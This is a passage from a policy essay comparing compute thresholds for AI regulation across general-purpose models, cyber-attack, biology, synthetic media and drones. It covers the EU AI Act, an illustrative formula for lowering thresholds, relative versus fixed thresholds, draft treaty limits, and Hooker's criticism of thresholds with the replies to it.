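Algorithmic progress is a reason to lower the threshold instead, since a given capability takes less compute to reach each year. Erben and colleagues avoid this problem by not using compute to track a fixed level of capability. Their approach fits the Act, which compares each model with the most advanced ones. But some dangers don't shrink when better models appear. GLM-5.3 could build complete software exploits while trailing the leading models by about half a year, and a threshold that always followed the leading models would eventually stop covering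 models like it.

This is a good reason to add capability tests rather than only move the threshold. Erben and colleagues also acknowledge that reasoning models and other new methods have weakened the link between pre-training compute and capability. They write that their advice would probably have been different a year earlier. Other studies in the same collection examine how to identify high-impact capabilities and whether a model's reach should count.

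The Commission can make either change without a new law. Article 51 requires it to update the threshold and add benchmarks or other indicators when technical progress makes this necessary. It would do so through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the governments of the member states normally have three months to block.

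## How to set compute tiers by domain

The EU's AI Act and the newer state laws in the US apply their compute thresholds only to general-purpose models. Anyone who wants to add a tier for a specialised domain, as the 2023 US executive order did for biology, first has to decide whether compute is a useful filter there. Heim and Koessler propose two conditions. Compute and risk must be strongly related, which usually means that scaling laws hold in the domain. The threshold must also be too high for most developers to reach, because an agency cannot supervise everyone who can train a model on a few graphics cards.

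The board game Hex shows why a domain has to meet both conditions. Compute predicts a Hex program's strength better than it predicts a language model's scores. But a single gaming graphics card can train a near-perfect player, so a compute threshold for Hex would apply to anyone with a gaming computer.

### Comparing the domains

The number of developers that can reach a threshold depends largely on price. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million in rented chips, on rather optimistic assumptions. At the same price per operation, 10^23 operations would cost $70,000 and 10^21 would cost $700. These figures leave out staff, data and failed experiments, so they don't show whether a developer that could afford the final run could also design it.

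| | General-purpose models | Cyber-attack | Biology | Synthetic media | Drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does ability rise with compute? | Yes, across large gaps | Probably, for building exploits | For some tasks, while others get worse | Weakly | Not measured |
| Spread at equal compute | 41-fold in efficiency | 33% and 81% on one test after the same pre-training | Some designs cannot do the task at all | Not measured, but a fast video model matched real footage | Not measured |
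| Least known compute (FLOP) | About 4 × 10^24 for reasoning close to o1's | Unpublished for exploit building | About 10^21 for useful protein tools | Under 10^21 for a speech model | Under 10^20 for racing |
| Who can afford that much | Well-funded companies | Unknown, but anyone can download some of the models | Most laboratories | Individuals | Individuals |
| Overlapping legitimate work | Nearly all uses | Software repair and defence | Medical research | Speech and film tools | Sport and inspection |
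| Better signal | Capability tests | Tests of exploit building | Training data and the tool's function | Purpose and safeguards | Purpose and tests of target tracking |

General-purpose models come closest to meeting both conditions. Their scores rise with compute when the differences in compute are large, and a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million, more than most universities and small companies can spend on one model. But the relation is loose, so a threshold has to be well below the amount of compute at which a typical model becomes worrying. The 41-fold gap in efficiency implies that an unusually efficient model could match a typical one with about a sixth of the compute.

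A separate threshold for cyber-attack skill would matter only if it were lower than the general one. It would then cover many ordinary coding models, because exploit-building skill seems to grow out of general programming ability. It makes more sense for the general threshold to trigger tests of exploit building. Developers would have to repeat those tests after each major round of post-training, since Kimi K3.1 Pro solved far more tasks than Kimi K3 after identical pre-training. No compute threshold of this kind would cover the ability to recognise flaws in selected code, which some small open models already have.

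Heim and Koessler apply their conditions only to biology, and they reach no firm view. They separate tools built for one task, such as AlphaFold 2, from language models trained on large amounts of biological sequence data. The tools need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models, so many developers could cross a threshold set for them, and data quality matters much more. Compute thresholds might make sense for the biological language models, but in 2024 there was little research on how they scale.

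Later results support this distinction. A threshold of around 10^23 FLOP could identify the most versatile protein language models. Many universities could afford the $70,000 that a training run of that size costs, but few models had come near that level by early 2024. A threshold low enough to include AlphaFold 2 would fail both conditions, because tools trained with similar compute have quite different abilities and a run of that size costs a few thousand dollars at most.

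Capability is a more direct signal in biology than compute, but it is harder to define, and two people are more likely to agree on a FLOP total. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares how AI companies word their own thresholds. Anthropic has one threshold for help with known chemical or biological weapons and another for help with novel ones, and the level that OpenAI calls "High" resembles the first. Anthropic's current policy no longer specifies in advance which test results would show that a model had crossed a threshold. The paper also quotes an assessment that the wording for novel weapons, taken at face value, would already apply to Claude Opus 4.7 and "many models".

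Synthetic media meets neither condition. Speech from a model that cost less than $700 to train can fool people, and more compute does little to make a short fake more convincing. The EU's ban on systems that make sexual images of identifiable people is based on a system's purpose and safeguards instead of its training compute.

A compute tier is also a poor fit for drone guidance because training a racing network costs less than $70 in computing. The racing results don't measure how skill grows with compute. Tests of tracking in unfamiliar surroundings would measure the danger better than any count of training operations.

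### An illustrative rule for lowering a threshold

Where a domain meets the conditions, officials still need a number, and they need to know how quickly it will go out of date. The following rule is an illustration and not an official method. It starts with the least compute at which the ability of concern has appeared and lowers it to allow for progress:

T = C / (m × g^t)

T is the threshold, C is the least compute at which the ability has appeared, m is the safety margin, g is the yearly gain in efficiency, and t is the number of years the threshold has to last. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears at 10^26 FLOP and officials add no margin (m = 1). *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of g from 3 to 60. The table also includes 16, the lower of the two estimates based on the cheapest model to reach a fixed score.

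| Yearly efficiency gain | Threshold for one year (FLOP) | For two years | For three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 16-fold | 6.3 × 10^24 | 3.9 × 10^23 | 2.4 × 10^22 |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^20 |

A threshold that has to last two years would be close to the EU's 10^25 FLOP at the slowest estimated rate. At the fastest, it would be 400 times lower and would cover GPT-3, a model from 2020. The ratio between the two thresholds grows by a factor of 20 with each extra year, so an agency that doesn't know the true rate has a strong reason to set its threshold for one year at a time.

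The fast rates are the least certain, though they seem the natural choice because a threshold has to catch the route to an ability that needs the least compute. After three years at the 60-fold rate, an ability that once took 10^26 FLOP would take roughly as much compute as NanoProof, a small theorem prover. It would be unwise to base a law on that projection.

The threshold also depends on the margin, m. Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators could allow a factor of about ten for future improvements in post-training. With m set to 10, the slowest rate gives a two-year threshold of 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, below the estimated compute of DeepSeek's R1.

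Heim and Koessler also argue that efficiency gains only set an upper limit on how fast a threshold has to fall. If defenders benefit more than attackers from better models, or society adapts, the same ability may become less dangerous. If tests show that models at some level pose little risk, officials can raise the threshold.

Most domains have no valid value for C, which is a larger difficulty. Anthropic hasn't published the training compute of Claude Mythos Preview, the first clear case of a model that builds exploits reliably, though a government with the legal power to demand the figure could obtain it. Published tests of specialised biological models measure skill at prediction, not the ability to cause an outbreak, so AlphaFold 2's low compute total is the wrong value for C. The known figure for racing drones is also wrong, because it applies to a different ability from the one that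 causes concern.

A value is available for speech models, just under 10^21 FLOP. With a threefold annual gain and no margin, the rule gives a two-year threshold of about 10^20 FLOP, roughly Epoch AI's figure for AlphaZero. That threshold would cover a vast amount of ordinary research.

Even for general-purpose models, C is only the lowest training compute at which anyone has observed the ability. Someone may already have reached it with less and not reported it. C is also not meaningful when much of the ability comes from tools or inference compute, as in AlphaProof Nexus.

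### Fixed thresholds and thresholds tied to the largest run

An agency could set the threshold relative to the largest training run so far, for example at a tenth of its compute, instead of choosing a number and revising it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models each kind of threshold would cover.

They worked from Epoch AI's data on 296 notable models released between 2017 and 2023. First they projected the world's total AI compute, which grew at a median of 4.1-fold a year in their simulation. They assigned 30 to 40 per cent of it to training models for release. The largest run typically took between 5 and 50 per cent of that share, and smaller models received compute in the same proportions as in the past. A thousand repetitions produced these medians, with 90 per cent ranges in brackets:

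| Models covered | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models so far above 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| All models so far above 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| New models that year within tenfold of the largest | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

The first two rows are running totals, so they can't be compared directly with the last row. The medians imply that about 22 models crossed 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and that about 48 will do so in 2028. A relative threshold would give examiners about 15 new models in each of those years.

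The simulated count stays steady partly because the method divides compute among models according to their size relative to the largest run. In the historical data, the number of models within tenfold of the largest run was 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021 and 11 in 2023. Kumar and Manning found that every actual count from 2020 to 2023 fell within their simulation's 90 per cent range, but the ranges were wide and the simulation had been fitted to data that included those years. The database also includes only notable models, so the true totals above a fixed threshold may be higher. Epoch AI's own projection, of ten notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026, is lower than Kumar and Manning's.

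A relative threshold requires a reliable figure for the compute used in the largest training run, which leading developers rarely publish. Kumar and Manning describe a version in which a regulator could use the largest existing model as the reference point for three months at a time. Developers would know their duties for that period, but one company's training run could change its competitors' duties in the next period.

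The more serious drawback is that a relative threshold rises while the compute needed for a known ability falls. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in the largest run, at 10^26 FLOP, when the relative threshold is 10^25. If the largest run's compute quadruples each year, the threshold will reach 1.6 × 10^26 after two years. If training efficiency triples each year, a developer could by then produce the same ability with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about one-fourteenth of the threshold. A threshold fixed at 10^25 would still just cover that model.

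A relative threshold therefore suits the search for new abilities, which tend to appear first where developers spend the most. For an ability that tests have already found, a fixed threshold that officials lower over time works better. The duties can also differ. Models near the frontier could face broad testing, while models above the fixed threshold could face a test for the known ability alone. Heim and Koessler argue that cruder proxies should trigger cheaper and less final requirements.

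Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP. The median forecast is that 24 models will exceed that level by the end of 2026, which is not far above the 10 to 20 that they want the threshold to cover. But the threshold would then be 25 times the training compute of a model like R1, instead of 2.5 times.

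### Draft treaties and exemptions for narrow systems

Proposals for international agreements use a much wider range of thresholds than laws do. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists proposals to regulate training above thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight later proposals, only four of which give figures. Two of those four would ban training above 10^27 FLOP and require licences above 10^25. A third, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), suggests an initial ceiling of 10^25 that regulators could revise quickly as methods improve.

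*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the strictest of the four and the most detailed about narrow systems. It drafts a treaty to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans until they can do so safely. The treaty would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. For existing models, it would ban further training of more than 10^23 FLOP.

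Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but they argue that nobody can confidently predict a new model's capabilities before training it. They chose 10^24 because it is below the level at which they expect danger with 2025 methods. They based the monitoring threshold of 10^22 more on who could reach it. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could perform 10^22 operations in about a week but would need two years to perform 10^24. Hobbyists would therefore be unlikely to cross the monitoring threshold by accident, and a small undeclared cluster would be too slow for a banned run.

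A cluster of 100 such chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in about four months. Scher and colleagues think that smaller clusters could be quite difficult to find. They also expect algorithmic progress to shrink the clusters that inspectors must monitor by about threefold a year. They propose restricting research into more efficient training, which amounts to reducing g in the illustrative rule instead of continually lowering the threshold.

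The draft applies to specialised systems by default. Training one AlphaFold 2 model would need no approval, but a new protein model trained with as much compute as ESM3, or a prover trained with as much as AlphaProof, would exceed the ban's threshold of 10^24 FLOP. Article IV therefore lets the treaty's technical body make exceptions for self-driving vehicles, medical technology, safety evaluations and other activities that its director-general considers safe. An exception could allow a run above the threshold under supervision, or make approval the normal outcome for a smaller run. The United States and China could each veto an exception.

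The EU's AI Act automatically exempts narrow systems from its general-purpose duties, whereas under this draft a developer would have to request an exemption. This gives officials a chance to examine a large protein model, but the draft doesn't specify what they should look for. Labelling a model "medical" doesn't establish that it is safe, because a useful medical tool can also be dangerous. Barnett would also permit training runs in narrow, safe domains, but adds that inspectors would have to verify that a chip cluster was running only the approved job.

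The thresholds would also miss copying that takes little compute. DeepSeek's distillation of R1 into a 14-billion-parameter model took 3.4 × 10^20 FLOP, about one-thirtieth of the level that needs approval. Barnett states that a training threshold works only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters and models below the threshold remain harmless. Such copying threatens both conditions. The draft treaty tries to satisfy them by preventing anyone from training a dangerous teacher model. It was never meant to address voice cloning or fake images.

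Another approach defines tiers partly by generality. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, recommends tiers based on autonomy (how independently a system acts), generality (the breadth of what it can do and learn) and intelligence (how well it performs tasks). It compares them to the five-tier US classification of drugs. Such a scheme could require registration for systems that are strong in two of these properties and advance approval for those strong in all three, with a compute cap as a backstop.

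AlphaFold 2 would rank high on intelligence alone, while an agent that finds and exploits software flaws without help could rank high on intelligence, generality and autonomy. These rankings reflect the difference between the two systems better than FLOP totals do. They again fit biology poorly, because a model that answered only questions about dangerous viruses would need a higher tier for its subject even though it would be neither general nor autonomous. Officials would also have to agree on how to measure the three properties, whereas they can estimate compute before training starts.

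### Hooker's criticism and the replies

Sara Hooker, then head of Cohere For AI, argued in a 2024 essay that compute thresholds as governments were using them would probably fail to reduce risk. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) summarises her case for policymakers. Medical thresholds for low birth weight and aviation thresholds for obstacles near airports measure things that are clearly and directly linked to harm. Compute is less directly linked, because better data, fine-tuning and new designs can raise capability without more compute, and much of the risk depends on how people use a model. Developers might also aim to stay below a threshold instead of making their models safer.

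As evidence, Cohere cites small models that outperform far larger ones, such as Llama 3 8B, which outperforms Falcon 180B. This comparison is weaker than it looks because it ranks models by parameter count, not training compute. Cohere also develops language models, so it has a commercial interest in how governments regulate them. Still, language models vary widely in efficiency, which supports Cohere's general point.

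Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* argues that a fixed threshold covers more small companies as chips get cheaper, but that raising it exempts small models with abilities that once required large ones. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 tried to protect small companies by adding a $100 million training-cost test to its threshold of 10^26 FLOP. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price, that sum bought about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. They cite an estimate that the compute available per dollar doubles every 2.1 years, so the same sum would buy 2.9 × 10^26 about two years later. The cost test eases the burden on small developers, but it raises the effective threshold as known abilities become cheaper to reproduce.

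Developers can also stay below a threshold deliberately. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways to do so: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a trained model, and using unusually large amounts of inference compute. Adding inference to the total would be awkward because, as *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out, the threshold would then depend on how someone uses a model as well as on the model itself. The same essay notes that a GPT-4-level model might be unable to make good use of 100,000 times more inference compute, so extra inference may not turn every small model into a frontier one.

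Defenders reply that critics judge thresholds against a purpose they were never meant to serve. Heim and Koessler make this criticism of Hooker's essay, which they think neglects the difference between deciding which models to examine and deciding which safeguards they need. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues for using compute because governments often learn of a model's capabilities only after training or release. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes thresholds as pragmatic compromises between what deserves scrutiny and what officials can measure.

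Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that compute thresholds protect small developers. Without such a filter, a government looking for dangerous abilities would have to require expensive tests of every new model, which large companies could afford but many startups could not. Other filters, such as the number of users, can be applied only after release. The article also claims that frontier language models had always been those trained with the most compute. That claim is less convincing now, since GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, but the main argument depends only on the weaker claim that models with unprecedented abilities will use much more compute than most others.

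For general-purpose models, the defenders of compute thresholds have the better case. Crossing the threshold leads to tests rather than a ban, so a large developer loses some time and money to a false alarm. Hooker is right that a fixed number will go out of date, but compute can still serve as a first filter with the dynamic thresholds that Cohere suggests.

Such a filter also depends on honest reporting. Ansari notes that the EU and US rules relied on developers' own compute figures, with no independent technical check. According to Transformer, a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model is unlikely to lie to a government about it. That is plausible for a frontier developer, but the argument doesn't apply to someone who trains a speech model for a few hundred dollars.

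For cyber-attack skill, the case for training-compute thresholds held when reliable exploit building first appeared, because it appeared in a frontier model that any sensible threshold would have covered. Within months, anyone could download GLM-5.3 and use the ability without training a model, so a training threshold was no longer of much use against them. Warning defenders and fixing software flaws quickly would help more.

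Hooker's criticism is strongest in biology, where data and design can matter more than scale. A threshold near 10^23 FLOP there can only justify asking developers questions, and tools below it would need controls based on their data or function.

For synthetic media and drones, the two sides hardly disagree. Transformer accepts that compute thresholds are poorly suited to non-consensual sexual imagery, and Heim and Koessler leave harms that depend on how people use a model to other rules. A threshold low enough to catch a voice-cloning model would also mainly burden students, hobbyists and small companies, whom a high threshold protects.
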